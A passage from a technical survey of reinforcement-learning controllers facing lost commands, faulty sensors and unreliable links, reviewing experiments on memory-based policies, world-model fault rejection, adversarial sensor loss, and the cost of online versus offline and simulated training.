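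The main baseline was DrQv2, a reinforcement learning method for images, combined with a neural image compressor. Above about 0.17 megabits per second, DrQv2 earned slightly higher returns than HR3L. But it needed a higher data rate than HR3L to reach 90% of the full return in 20 of the 25 tasks, by 18.8% on average. Compressing and decompressing an image took almost a full 10-millisecond step, around ten times as long as HR3L's encoding, and so delayed the controller's observations by one more step.

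The last tests combined several faults. With the milder packet loss, a 20-millisecond delay and a limit of 0.15 megabits per second, HR3L lost 19.3% of its return and DrQv2 lost 44.4%. With 5G delays and limited capacity, HR3L lost 34.9% and DrQv2 lost 59.4%. Talli and colleagues trained DrQv2 at a central computer with every state available, which they describe as an ideal process. This may have put DrQv2 at a disadvantage and could explain part of the difference, because its training included no missing states.

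All these tests also assume that commands reach the machine, that the controller receives each reward immediately, and that the exchange at the end of each round has no errors. The last assumption is reasonable because this exchange is not urgent and the link can resend lost packets.

### Late and lost commands

A controller cannot know in advance how long a command will take to arrive. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025) describes a controller that sends a packet with separate actions for each possible delay. A buffer at the machine then selects the actions that match the packet's actual delay. The selection happens there because the delay is not known in time anywhere else.

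Wafi (2026), in *On the Comparison of Reinforcement Learning and Adaptive Control for Linear Systems*, tested two controllers on a link that loses each command independently, with a probability of 15%, 30% or more than 50%. Both controllers receive every reading. They control a linear machine with two state variables. The machine is unstable, with a growth factor of about 1.22 per step, which rises to 1.41 when the machine changes partway through a run.

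One controller is adaptive and multiplies the state by a gain that it adjusts according to how the machine responds. The other is a neural network trained with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a standard online method. DDPG settled the machine faster under its training conditions, but the adaptive controller was more robust when the link lost commands. Wafi gives the packet-loss results only as plotted curves, so the size of the difference is hard to judge. In tests that varied the machine's instability, DDPG failed once the growth factor reached about 1.7, while the adaptive controller still worked at 4.2.

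Only the adaptive controller received *acknowledgements*, messages indicating whether each command arrived. It needs them because it learns from the machine's response. When a command is lost, the machine drifts as though the command had been too weak, and without acknowledgements the controller may change a gain that was correct. With them, it skips the adjustment at that step. According to Wafi, the stability guarantee without acknowledgements holds only for loss rates of at most 50%.

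DDPG was also at a disadvantage because it trained only on the unchanged machine, with no lost commands and always starting at the target. Its policy was fixed before the tests, so it could not adapt to the change. Adding acknowledgements to its input would probably have helped little, because the policy receives the full current state and can correct the effect of a lost command at the next step. To use them, it would need training on many different machines with lost commands, and a memory of recent states, commands and acknowledgements from which to work out how the machine had changed. The experiment therefore shows that a controller designed for lost commands and a changed machine outperformed one trained without either. It does not show whether adaptive control is more robust than reinforcement learning in general.

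Wafi attributes the adaptive controller's robustness to its stability guarantee, but the guarantee covers little of what the experiment tested. With the example's numbers, the theorem's condition holds up to a loss rate of about 19% before the machine changes and about 12% afterwards, so it covers only the 15% test, and only until the change. The changed machine has a squared growth factor of 2, so no controller could keep its mean squared distance from the target bounded at loss rates above 50%. A plotted run can still settle at such a loss rate if it happens to contain no long gap.

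## Simulation experiments in which single sensors fail or mislead

A policy can use its other sensors to compensate for a failed one only if it was trained on sensor failures and can identify which reading to replace.

### The Real-World Reinforcement Learning suite

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues carried out an early systematic test in 2020 with their Real-World Reinforcement Learning suite, a set of simulated machines on which the user can switch on faults and set their severity. The suite applies dropped-sensor and stuck-sensor faults separately to each number in the frame, and it gives the policy no availability mask.

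| Fault | What the policy receives | Severity tested |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped sensor | Zero for a fixed number of steps | Up to 70% chance of failing, for up to 50 steps |
| Stuck sensor | The last value for a fixed number of steps | The same |
| Noise | The reading plus a random error | Standard deviation up to 2.3 |
| Observation delay | An older frame | Up to 20 steps |
| Dummy sensors | Extra readings that are pure noise | Up to 100 extra readings |

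The experiments used two online learning methods, D4PG (an extension of DDPG) and DMPO, which works on a different principle. Each method learned to control a simulated cart that has to swing up a pole, a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. Each run lasted 30,000 episodes, with five random seeds per setting. Performance was measured as the average return over the last 100 episodes, where the maximum return is 1,000.

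The faults were present throughout training, so the results show how well a policy can learn to perform despite a fault. They are not comparable with the collapse in performance that Hu and colleagues found in policies trained without lost frames.

Even with this practice, dropped and stuck sensors significantly reduced the final return. At low fault levels, stuck sensors did less harm than dropped ones. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues remark on this difference because they regard the underlying information as the same in both cases. But D4PG and DMPO trained networks that use only the current frame. For such a network, a stuck reading still shows roughly where the joint is, whereas a dropped sensor's zero looks like a genuine reading of zero. The information would be the same for a policy with memory, which could look up the last good reading itself.

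Dummy sensors hardly affected the final return on three of the four machines, though they slowed learning a little on the walker. A policy can learn to ignore a sensor that is always useless, but it learns to rely on one that usually works, so its failures are more dangerous.

The suite also has three tests that combine the faults with other difficulties, such as late commands and robots whose limbs change length. In the easy version, each difficulty by itself was mild enough for the methods to nearly reach their best return. Readings and commands were each delayed by three steps, and each reading had a 1% chance of dropping to zero and a 1% chance of freezing, for one step. In the hard version, the delays were nine steps, and each fault had a 10% chance of starting and lasted ten steps. If a new fault can begin only after the previous one of its kind has ended, each reading is zero or frozen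 about 78% of the time.

| Machine | D4PG: none | Easy | Hard | DMPO: none | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 860 | 482 | 108 | 859 | 464 | 138 |
| Walker | 983 | 514 | 60 | 978 | 474 | 63 |
| Four-legged robot | 999 | 788 | 281 | 998 | 568 | 145 |
| Humanoid | 934 | 103 | 1 | 788 | 1 | 1 |

Difficulties that are harmless one at a time can therefore halve the return when they occur together. The four-legged robot lost the least and the humanoid the most, although they have similar numbers of readings (78 and 67). Dulac-Arnold and colleagues attribute a similar ranking in another of their tests to how stable each robot is, which agrees with the theory for linear machines. The combined tests don't show how much of the loss came from sensor faults. In the easy version, the delays probably caused more of it, because they add up to six steps while the sensor faults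 are rare and brief.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues also tried offline training on recordings made with the easy combination switched on. A method called CRR had learned to walk reasonably well with both the walker and the four-legged robot from fault-free recordings. When the recordings included the faults, it learned to walk only with the four-legged robot, and not very well. DeFog's task was easier in this respect because its recordings were complete.

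### Policies with and without memory

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues suggest that a policy with memory might cope better with faulty sensors. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues tested several kinds of memory and gave every policy an availability mask.

In their two-layer failure model, a reading arrives only if both the sensor and its group are working, which is the case about 61% of the time. Nearly all failures are group failures, because a single sensor fails with a probability of only 1% per step, against 55% for a group. The sensors form three groups, so all three are working in about 24% of steps and all three are down in about 5%. (The paper gives 60% as the "effective recovery rate", but its own formula for that quantity multiplies the two recovery probabilities of 90%, which gives 81%. The 60% is close to the share of time for which a sensor works.)

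The paper counts eight policies but names seven.

| Network | How it uses the past |
|---|---|
| MLP (the plain network) | Not at all |
| GRU | Keeps a summary and uses learned gates to decide how much of it to replace at each step |
| LRU, LinOSS (state-space models) | Keep a summary and update it with a linear formula |
| Transformer | Compares the recent frames with one another |
| UniTS | Does the same for each sensor separately, then combines the sensors |
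| GTrXL | Combines comparison of frames with a carried-over memory |

The Transformer keeps the most recent frames in a buffer and turns each one into a vector hᵢ. It then calculates a score eᵢ for each vector and gives it the weight

αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ).

The policy acts on the weighted sum of the vectors, so a frame in which most sensors worked can receive more weight than the frames around it. The buffer holds readings and masks but no past actions, so the network does not receive the augmented state directly.

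Vogt-Lowell and colleagues trained all policies with PPO for a million steps under the same settings, using eight random seeds, once with every sensor working and once with some failing. They then ran 100 evaluation episodes across the seeds and compared the median returns.

Memory often did not help when every sensor worked, although on HalfCheetah the Transformer did best and the GRU and LRU also did well. On the harder robots, the networks with memory performed worse than the plain one, by varying amounts. In these simulations one frame contains nearly everything the policy needs, so a larger network has more to learn but gains little from memory. Adding memory in case a sensor fails may therefore reduce performance somewhat when all sensors work.

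When sensors failed, the Transformer had the highest median return on all four robots. The plain network's return fell sharply on Hopper and Walker2d. The GRU, the state-space models and GTrXL occasionally beat it slightly, but more often they had more episodes with very low returns. On Ant, most networks with memory gained little from it. UniTS did poorly in every setting, perhaps because it combines sensor readings late, and a policy needs several readings together to infer a missing one.

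Vogt-Lowell and colleagues argue that recurrent networks treat every input alike and depend on a regular stream, so gaps disrupt the summary of past inputs they carry forward. A Transformer uses attention to weight frames, so it can skip a gap and use whichever earlier frame has the missing reading.

This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it well. With these failure rates, about nine in ten missing readings were available one step earlier. A recurrent network therefore rarely has to remember anything for long, and its poor results may be due more to difficulty in training than to limited memory. The shared settings may have suited some networks better than others, and the recurrent ones had four layers while the Transformer had two. GTrXL was not robust even though it also uses attention. On HalfCheetah, the Transformer did best even when every sensor worked, so its lead when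 sensors failed may have little to do with missing readings.

### Training the belief before the policy

A policy with memory usually has to learn from the reward alone how to estimate what the machine is doing and how to respond. In *MEMBOT*, Noronha and Liang (2025) trained this estimate, called the belief, first. Their tests removed whole frames rather than single sensors, but the idea applies to both.

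Training begins offline, with expert recordings of simulated robot-arm tasks in which a program can replace some frames with zeros. A memory network turns the history into a belief. From this belief, one network predicts the expert's action and another reconstructs the observation. The training loss is

imitation loss + λ × reconstruction loss,

with λ = 1. The second phase trains a policy for each task online for 100,000 steps, using SAC. It lowers λ to 0.1 and continues to adjust the memory network together with the policy. The separation is therefore only partial, since the expert's actions shape the belief in the first phase and the reward shapes it in the second.

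The simpler of the two memory networks updates its summary h from each observation o by

h(t) = tanh(W₁ · h(t−1) + W₂ · o(t) + b).

When a frame is missing, o is zero and the middle term disappears, so the network in effect predicts the new summary from the previous one alone. Noronha and Liang call this a state-space model and compare it with an LSTM (a common recurrent network) and a policy without memory. The table shows success rates on three tasks.

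| Task | Memory | All frames | 80% of frames | 50% of frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide a plate | State-space | 95% | 45% | 9% |
| | LSTM | 51% | 27% | 5% |
| | None | 46% | 24% | 1% |
| Press a handle | State-space | 82% | 62% | 7% |
| | LSTM | 48% | 28% | 3% |
| | None | 39% | 20% | 1% |
| Close a drawer | State-space | 54% | 58% | 62% |
| | LSTM | 72% | 72% | 66% |
| | None | 64% | 55% | 37% |

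With half of the frames missing, Noronha and Liang's method kept less than 10% of its best performance on the plate and handle tasks. They claim that it keeps 65% to 80%, but this holds only for the drawer task. In Karamzade and colleagues' delay tests, even a controller that treated old images as current always succeeded on that task.

On the plate task, too, the state-space version led mostly because it was already the better policy when no frames were missing. With 80% of the frames, it kept 47% of its full success rate, while the policy without memory kept 51%. On the handle task, the state-space version was somewhat more robust, keeping 76% of its full success rate compared with 52% for the policy without memory.

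The evidence for training the belief separately is weaker still. Leaving out the reconstruction loss lowered the LSTM's success rate by less than two percentage points at every drop rate, and no memory network in the comparison skipped the first phase. The results support giving the policy a memory but don't show that the belief needs separate training.

### Why a wrong reading is harder than a missing one

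Engineers divide the handling of sensor faults into detection (noticing that something is wrong), isolation (finding the faulty sensor) and recovery (managing without it). If a mask marks a reading as missing, the controller can go straight to recovery. A wrong reading requires all three steps, any of which can fail.

Suppose again that a joint turns 2 degrees per step and was last at 12 degrees, so the controller predicts 14, but the sensor reads 17. Either the sensor has developed a bias of 3 degrees, or something has knocked the joint 3 degrees forward.

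| | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading in both cases | 17 | 19 | 21 |
| True angle if the sensor is biased | 14 | 16 | 18 |
| True angle after a knock | 17 | 19 | 21 |

The controller can't tell a biased angle sensor from a real knock, even if it waits, because the readings are the same in both cases. Whether it trusts or rejects the sensor, it will be wrong in one of them. A speed sensor would distinguish the two, because it would show 5 degrees per step at the moment of a knock but 2 degrees per step throughout if the angle sensor were biased. This is why safety-critical machines often carry several sensors for the same quantity. Disagreement between two sensors reveals a fault, and a third usually lets the controller identify the faulty one.

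A frozen reading can be harder still to detect. Suppose the a = 1.2 machine is at its target when its sensor freezes at 0. The controller predicts 0, reads 0 and commands nothing. Any disturbance then grows unchecked while the reading still matches the prediction. The only clue may be that the reading no longer fluctuates, whereas a working sensor's readings normally do.

A slow drift can also escape detection if the controller corrects its estimate with each reading it accepts. The estimate then follows the drift, so no single reading differs much from the prediction.

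### Rejecting readings that surprise a world model

A world model predicts what the real sensors should report, so it can act as an additional sensor. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025) used these predictions to decide which readings to ignore. Their main experiments use Dreamer-v3, the world model that DA-Dreamer builds on.

At each step, the model predicts a summary z of the situation from its history h. It then makes another estimate of z that also uses the new readings x. The *surprise* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

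surprise = KL[ q(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h) ].

The surprise is zero if the readings leave the prediction unchanged. For two bell curves of equal width, it is half the squared distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations. A reading that shifts the estimate by three standard deviations therefore gives a surprise of 4.5.

With several sensors, the method works as follows:

1. The program calculates the surprise for each sensor by itself, with all the others masked.
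2. It ranks the sensors from most to least surprising.
3. Starting with the full set, it masks the sensors one after another in that order and calculates the surprise each time.
4. It gives the policy the summary with the lowest surprise.

With seven sensors, the shortcut takes at most 14 calculations, whereas trying every combination would take more than 100. In driving tests, the shortcut usually performed about as well as the full search. The program also masks sensors at random during training, because a missing camera would also count as surprising under a world model trained without such examples.

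Choosing the lowest surprise is inherently risky because a sensor that contributes no information never contradicts the prediction. If something unexpected really happens, the cameras that show it will produce more surprise than those that miss it, so the method could in principle discard the views that matter.

Zollicoffer and colleagues ran tests in Safety Gymnasium, where small simulated robots have to avoid hazards, and in CARLA, a driving simulator. They corrupted the images with random noise, glare, flickering contrast, blocked regions or delay, and gave the policy no information about which sensors were corrupted. In CARLA, up to five sensors failed together. As failures accumulated, the ordinary world-model agent's score often fell to near zero or below, while the surprise-based method's score generally declined only mildly.

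A rival method, the Random Masked Encoder, also trains with randomly masked sensors but cannot decide which ones to mask when it runs. It was less erratic than the ordinary agent, but glare and delay still harmed its performance, and it did worse than the surprise-based method. Training with missing sensors is therefore of limited use if the policy must work out for itself which sensors to treat as missing. The tests were favourable in that at least one sensor always remained intact. Delayed images were the hardest case and reduced the score on all three driving tasks.

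### A single camera

With only one camera, the controller can rely only on its own prediction when an image is faulty. Zollicoffer and colleagues have the world model reconstruct each image and measure how much the reconstruction differs from the original. If the difference is more than five standard deviations from its average in normal driving, the controller rejects the image and continues from its prediction. Otherwise it uses a cleaned-up version of the image.

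The reconstruction deliberately does not use the history. If it relied on the prediction, the prediction could drift during a long run of rejected images until a good image looked wrong, and the controller might then never accept another. But without the history, the test can only detect images that look abnormal in themselves, so it would miss a frozen image, which looks normal. The single-camera tests did not expose this weakness because they contained no frozen or delayed images.

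On a four-lane driving task, the method scored highest under all five kinds of image corruption tested. The share of corrupted images affected performance more than the severity of the corruption, probably because an image that the controller rejects does the same harm however corrupted it is.

Zollicoffer and colleagues also tried other ways to decide which images to reject. One was a classifier, an ordinary image-recognition network trained on 200,000 images to tell clean images from those with random noise. Another was the surprise measure from the multi-sensor method, which needs no examples of faults. The table gives average scores with 75% of the images corrupted.

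| Corruption | Classifier trained on random noise | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 572 | 242 |
| Blocked regions | 484 | 276 |
| Colour fringes | −188 | 106 |
| Glare | −578 | 100 |
| Flickering contrast | −466 | 72 |

The classifier was much better at the fault it had trained on and also coped with blocked regions, but it failed on the other three. Surprise was mediocre on every fault but never failed badly. Scores varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of roughly 130 to 630, so small differences mean little. A designer who knows which fault to expect should probably train a detector for it and keep a general method for the rest.

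### Hiding the sensor that matters most

Random failures mostly hit sensors that the policy can do without. Stahlhofen, Hermes and colleagues (2026), in *ADMISSABLE*, trained policies against an adversary that hides the readings whose loss does the most damage. They call this *adversarial missingness*. The adversary may hide up to k readings, and its choice u stays the same for the whole episode, like a sensor that has broken for good. If v(π, u) is the expected return of policy π with the readings in u hidden, the aim is to find

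the policy π with the largest value of min over u of v(π, u).

Earlier work on adversaries in reinforcement learning mostly studied small, bounded disturbances. This idea comes from image recognition, where an attacker may change every pixel, but only by an amount too small for a person to notice.

| | Readings affected | Size of the change | Choice of readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random loss | Any | The whole reading | By chance |
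| Small bounded disturbance | Possibly all | At most a small limit ε for each | By an adversary |
| Adversarial missingness | At most k | The whole reading | By an adversary |

A guarantee against small disturbances doesn't cover a missing sensor. If the limit is 0.1 and a sensor reads 2, replacing that reading with zero changes it by twenty times the limit. Raising the limit to 2 would cover the missing sensor, but it would also let an adversary change every other reading by up to 2, and probably no policy could work under those conditions. Stahlhofen and colleagues also question whether an attacker is more likely to shift all of a robot's readings slightly than to disable a few sensors. People can't easily check most sensor readings by eye, so a missing one may go unnoticed too.

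Training uses SAC and hides one reading per episode. The policy receives a zero in its place and a mask that marks it. Every 5,000 steps, the program hides each reading in turn, runs some episodes and records the average return aᵢ. It then hides reading i with a probability proportional to

1 / (aᵢ − l + ε),

where l is a lower bound on the return, set to 0, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the returns with three different sensors hidden are 1,000, 500 and 100, the program hides these sensors in 8%, 15% and 77% of the following episodes. Stahlhofen and colleagues keep some randomness because a policy that always trained without the same sensor might forget how to manage without the others.

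They compared adversarial training with training that hid every reading equally often, on three MuJoCo robots with five runs each. They measured the return with the most damaging reading hidden. Adversarial training did better on all three robots, and its advantage grew with the number of readings, from Hopper (11 readings) to Walker (17) to Ant (105). On Ant, the policy trained with random losses failed catastrophically when it lost its most important reading.

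Much of this pattern comes from how often each controller trains without its most important reading. With uniform training, this happens in about 9% of episodes for Hopper but only about 1% for Ant. An average over all missing readings would also hide the problem, because one disastrous case among 105 barely changes the average.

Setting l = 0 may make the adversary less random than intended. If the return with one sensor hidden is zero or below, the formula gives that sensor a weight of about 100 million, and the program hides it in almost every episode until the next update. This concentrates training on the weakest point but brings back the risk of forgetting.

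The policy in these experiments has no memory, so it can't calculate speed from successive positions when the speed reading is lost. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues tested policies with memory, but only with brief, random failures. Training a policy with memory against an adversary would be an obvious next experiment. Both studies also mark every missing reading with a mask, so neither covers a sensor that keeps reporting plausible but wrong values.

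Finding which sensor reading is most damaging to lose takes many additional trials. An Ant episode can last 1,000 steps, so even one episode for each of the 105 readings can take 105,000 steps, about twenty times the 5,000 training steps between updates. The researchers used such trials to measure the baseline's performance but not to train it. If the adversary could hide two readings, there would be another 5,460 pairs to test. Stahlhofen and colleagues leave more efficient ways of scoring them to future work.

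## Why online training data are costly and unsafe to collect

Training on the real machine, over the real link, exposes a learner to the same losses and faults it will face later. Almost all the experiments described so far used a simulator or old recordings instead, because trials on a machine take time, wear out its parts and sometimes break it.

### Machine time

A simulator can run faster than real time and in hundreds of copies, whereas there is often only one physical machine. One training run of one million steps, a common length in the simulation experiments, would take 2.2 hours at 8 milliseconds a step (as in Hopper and Walker2d) or 13.9 hours at 50 milliseconds (as in HalfCheetah and Ant), excluding resets. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues' comparison covers seven named networks, these four robots, eight seeds and two training conditions. It would take about 3,600 hours, or 150 days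 without a break, on machines with the same step lengths.

Some methods would use most of this time for tests. On Ant, even the shortest version of Stahlhofen and colleagues' search for the most damaging missing reading would take about an hour and a half on a machine after every four minutes of training. Online training would take far too long on slower systems. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues mention industrial systems that act hours apart, and even at one step per hour, a million steps would take 114 years.

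A working machine also does its job badly while it learns. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues measure this loss as

(K · R* − sum of the returns in the first K episodes) / R*,

where K is the number of episodes before the learner settles and R* is the average return of the best final policy. The result is a number of episodes. A learner that needs 1,000 episodes and averages 60% of the best return on the way has lost 400 episodes' worth of work.

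### Resets, wear and supervision

Most simulated tasks restart from the same position after a fall, which takes almost no time in a simulator. The online stage of OnDeFog, by Yotsufuji and colleagues, has 1,500 episodes. If a person needed 30 seconds to reset a real robot for each episode, the resets alone would take 12.5 hours.

Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Ant*, avoided most resets by changing the task. Their small four-legged robot, modelled on the simulated Ant, earns reward by walking in a given direction. When it leaves a 30 cm-radius circle, the program points the rewarded direction back towards the centre, so nobody has to carry the robot to a starting point. The robot learned to walk in every 80-minute trial, with both a simple learning method and SAC. At SAC's step length of 0.12 seconds, a trial has about 40,000 steps, a twenty-fifth of the number usually used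 in simulation.

People still had to stop some trials to free the robot's legs from its power and data cables. One leg broke during the experiments, and the repair took less than ten minutes. During development, impacts wore down the feet and cracked the shell and leg housings, and the motors' plastic gears wore out. Lupu and colleagues also shortened SAC's opening phase of purely random actions from 5,000 steps to 2,000 (from ten minutes to four), partly because random actions could damage the robot.

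A humanoid falls more easily than a four-legged robot. In *Robot Trains Robot*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) hung a 3.4 kg humanoid from a robot arm by four elastic ropes. The arm follows the humanoid as it walks on a treadmill, and when a sensor detects a fall, the arm lifts it for the next attempt. The arm also gradually lowers so the humanoid carries more of its own weight. A policy already trained in simulation doubled its walking speed after 20 minutes of this training. In a separate task, the humanoid learned to swing from the ropes in 15 minutes without simulation. The arm saves a person's time during training but adds engineering work beforehand, because someone has to design its schedule for each task.

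Robot arms need less protection against falls, but they often need a person to intervene. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a learned recovery policy took over many of these interventions on five real tasks, and the average success rate reached 89.67%. On some tasks, however, the learner had no further successes to learn from until a person took control. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu et al., 2026) calls supervision a "human bottleneck" because fatigue, slow reactions and cost limit how long a person can watch.

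| Training on hardware | Time | Help and damage |
|---|---|---|
| Walking on four legs, from scratch (Lupu and colleagues) | 80 minutes per trial | People untangled cables; one broken leg |
| Faster walking on two legs, after simulation (Hu, Shi and colleagues) | 20 minutes | A robot arm held, caught and reset the robot |
| Five robot-arm tasks (*UniIntervene++*) | 29 to 131 minutes, 18,000 to 82,000 steps | A recovery policy and a person intervened |

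These times exclude much of the preparation. For the simpler of their two methods, Lupu and colleagues first tried 100 combinations of settings in simulation, with ten random seeds each.

A graph of return against training time also does not show the damage done during training. *SafeExplorer* (2026) therefore counts the falls before a simulated robot first reaches a given return and stays there. It averages this count over successful runs only, so a method that keeps falling in the other runs can look safer than it is. The number of successful runs, which *SafeExplorer* also reports, is therefore just as important.

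### Exploring with missing readings

A learner explores by trying actions whose results it can't yet predict, so it needs the next reading to find out what happened. If the motor of the a = 1.2 machine can deliver at most 1.2, it cannot bring the machine back from a distance of more than 6. Suppose the machine is at its target when the learner tries a command of +1. The distance becomes 1, the next reading shows this, and a command of −1.2 brings the machine back. But if the link fails just after the trial command, a policy that holds the last reading still receives 0 and commands nothing. The distance then grows by a fifth at every step, and ten steps later it is 6.19, too far for the motor to bring the machine back.

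A controller that takes its own commands into account would calculate that the distance is 1 and correct it. But a network has to learn this calculation, and it hasn't done so early in training, when it explores most.

Lost readings can also disable the safeguards. A supervisor watching over the same link sees outdated information, and an automatic cut-off at the far end of the link receives no readings to react to. A cut-off on the machine, connected directly to the sensors, still works if only the link fails, but not if the sensor it relies on has failed. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) argues that, in any case, a learner should not count on such a fallback.

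Real falls often have more than one cause. According to *SafeFall* (2025), which is based partly on hardware experiments with humanoids, typical combinations are a drifting sensor and an outside force, or a foot that slips while commands are late. Exploration adds another disturbance, and a robot that could withstand either a gap in the readings or an odd exploratory command may not withstand both.

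Missing readings can also affect which data the learner collects later, because a wrong guess at a missing value may lead it to choose a different action. *Missing Data Multiple Imputation for Tabular Q-Learning in Online RL* (Chasalow, Wu and Murphy, 2025) contrasts this with offline learning, where the analyst can wait until there are enough data for stable guesses. The paper suggests keeping several guesses for each missing value and learning from all of them. It describes its evidence, which comes from a small grid world, as preliminary.

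### Where training on the machine is already practical

The hardware runs above are a serious objection to the idea that online training is too expensive, because an hour or two of robot time costs much less than paying an engineer to build an accurate simulator. In *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Tasks with a Parallel Soft Robot* (2025), a soft robot learned balancing tasks in a single episode, without simulation. Halfway through some training episodes, the researchers buckled or broke half of its actuators, and the robot learned almost as well as it did undamaged.

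These successes have much in common. The robots are small, soft or fixed to a bench, or something catches them when they fall. The program can measure the reward and start the next attempt quickly, with or without help, and there is usually a person in the room. Parts are also cheap. The standard Open Ant costs about $2,200, and its legs are 3D-printed.

The operators of a machine under remote control are often too far away to help when it falls over or gets stuck. The experiments also provide little evidence about bad readings, because the Open Ant sends its readings through a USB cable and the bolt cutter damaged the soft robot's actuators, not its sensors. Online training is practical for some machines on a bench, but the experiments don't show that it is practical for a drone or a vehicle whose link keeps failing. There seems to be no fundamental obstacle to training a cheap robot online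 in a padded room with a deliberately unreliable link.

### Learning from recorded trials

Offline training avoids new trials altogether. Many machines already have a controller, and its logs can supply the data. The central difficulty is that the learner tends to overrate actions that the recordings don't contain. Many methods estimate the value Q of taking action a in state s, meaning the reward still to come, by moving the estimate towards

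r + γ · (the largest value of Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′),

where s′ is the next state and r the reward. Suppose that three actions are possible in s′ and that each would really earn 10. The recordings contain only the first, and the learner's estimates are 10, 7 and 14. The formula picks the 14, because it always picks the most flattering error. With γ = 0.99, the estimate for the step before is then almost 4 too high, and the error spreads backwards from there. An online learner would try the third action, receive 10 and correct its estimate. An offline learner never finds out.

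Xu and colleagues describe two common ways to handle actions outside the recordings. One is to give those actions low values, as in conservative Q-learning (CQL). The other is to keep the policy close to the recorded actions, as TD3+BC does by adding an imitation term. A sequence model such as the Decision Transformer does not estimate action values, but it depends heavily on good behaviour in the recordings.

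None of these responses fully solves the problem of lost readings. They all steer the learner towards actions already tried in similar states. If a long gap in readings pushes the machine into a state that the recordings never reached, every action there is untried, so caution about untried actions doesn't help the learner choose. Logs from well-run systems rarely cover such states, and Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester expect violations of safety limits to be very rare in these logs.

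An offline policy is also hard to check before it runs. One method, *importance sampling*, gives recorded episodes more weight if the new policy would have been more likely to choose the same actions. At each step, the new policy's probability of choosing the recorded action is divided by the old controller's, and the episode's weight is the product of these ratios. If the new policy is only 10% more likely to choose the recorded action at each step, the weight after 100 steps is about 13,800. A few episodes can then dominate the estimate. The alternative is to test the policy on a model learned from the same data, but the model is then unreliable in the same situations as the policy.

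### Simulated faults

In a simulator, a policy can fall over thousands of times without damaging the real machine. *Domain randomisation* varies properties such as mass, friction and delay between simulated episodes, in the hope that the real machine will fall within the range of variation covered in training. The designer can vary faults in the same way, by dropping frames or freezing sensors at random.

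How well training in simulation works depends on the fault model. Suppose the real link loses 10% of frames, in bursts that average ten steps. A million steps simulated with these bursts contain about 3,900 gaps of ten steps or more. If the designer knows only the drop rate and simulates independent losses, a million steps will almost certainly contain no such gap, so the policy will train at the correct drop rate but without the long gaps that matter most.

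*SafeFall* shows a better way to build such a model. It identified six causes of falls from hardware experiments, then reproduced them in simulation, one to three at a time, matching how often each combination occurred on the real robot. It used the resulting 81,920 simulated trajectories to train one network to predict falls and another to limit the damage. The approach needs a record of real failures, which a new machine doesn't have.

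Hu, Shi and colleagues warn that badly chosen randomisation can make a policy too cautious or leave it unable to adapt, so training on a very wide range of faults is not necessarily safer. For example, a policy trained throughout on ten-step gaps in its readings may make a robot walk slowly even when every reading arrives.

Simulators can also misrank policies, even without faults. Lupu and colleagues trained 2,304 policies in simulation without domain randomisation, each for the equivalent of about 13 hours, which would have taken a single robot three and a half years. All ten of the policies they tried on the real robot could walk in the right direction, but the best one in simulation was sixth best on hardware. Simulation was useful for producing policies that work, but a designer would still need the real robot to choose between them.

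### Short training on the machine

A controller can learn mostly from recordings or simulation, and a short period of supervised training on the machine can then correct the remaining errors. Hu, Shi and colleagues first trained a policy in simulation with an extra input, a vector z of very few numbers that describes the simulated robot's physical properties. They then searched for a single z that worked reasonably well across all the simulated variations. On the real humanoid, they adjusted only z and a new critic, and kept the policy network fixed. When they adjusted the whole network instead, its performance first improved and then collapsed.

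Changing so little makes the training quick, but it probably also limits what the training can correct. The vector z can only select among behaviours that the policy learned in simulation. If no sensor froze in simulation, no value of z is likely to produce a good response to a frozen sensor.

The supervisor's workload tends to fall as training proceeds. In *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026), one operator took control when failure was close but still avoidable, such as when a gripper began to release a plate in the wrong place. Human control made up 15% to 20% of steps early in training and at most 3% near the end.

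But people don't always choose good corrections. *Q-OIL* (2026) had eight people supervise a simulated robot, and their actions were better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the case. The timing of corrections also matters. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) recommends that the operator complete the first three to five episodes, then let the robot explore within safe limits until time runs out, stepping in again only after five failures in a row. The operators could not follow this procedure strictly. Someone supervising over a bad link would presumably make worse and later corrections than these people did.

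A short run also contains few rare faults. If the link fails badly once every ten hours on average, a 131-minute run has only about a 20% chance of including such a failure. The designer can instead have the software deliberately withhold readings from the policy, while the supervisor and the automatic cut-off still receive all of them. The policy then controls real movement with readings missing, under far safer conditions than a real outage.

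### Logs recorded through bad sensors and links

DeFog, like most offline methods, assumes complete recordings. A remotely controlled machine's log may have gaps if it was sent over the same unreliable link as the sensor readings. Storing a copy on the machine is an inexpensive way to avoid these gaps, but the copy would still contain errors from faulty sensors and actions that the controller chose from old readings.

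*Drift Q-Learning* (2026) studied a related problem by replacing 20% to 40% of the actions with random ones during data collection. The resulting data resemble a log from a poor controller more than one from a poor sensor. On a simulated task with a cube, the paper's method did best at every level of randomness. In a maze, another method, ReBRAC, did better than it at the lower levels but worse at 40%.

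*Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) distinguishes three approaches to handling wrong entries in logs: making value estimates less sensitive to errors, using sequence models, and cleaning the log before training.

Xu and colleagues' sequence model, the Robust Decision Transformer (RDT), adds three things to the ordinary Decision Transformer:

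1. During training, it sets random entries of each token to zero, so that the network doesn't rely on any single one. DeFog hides whole frames instead.
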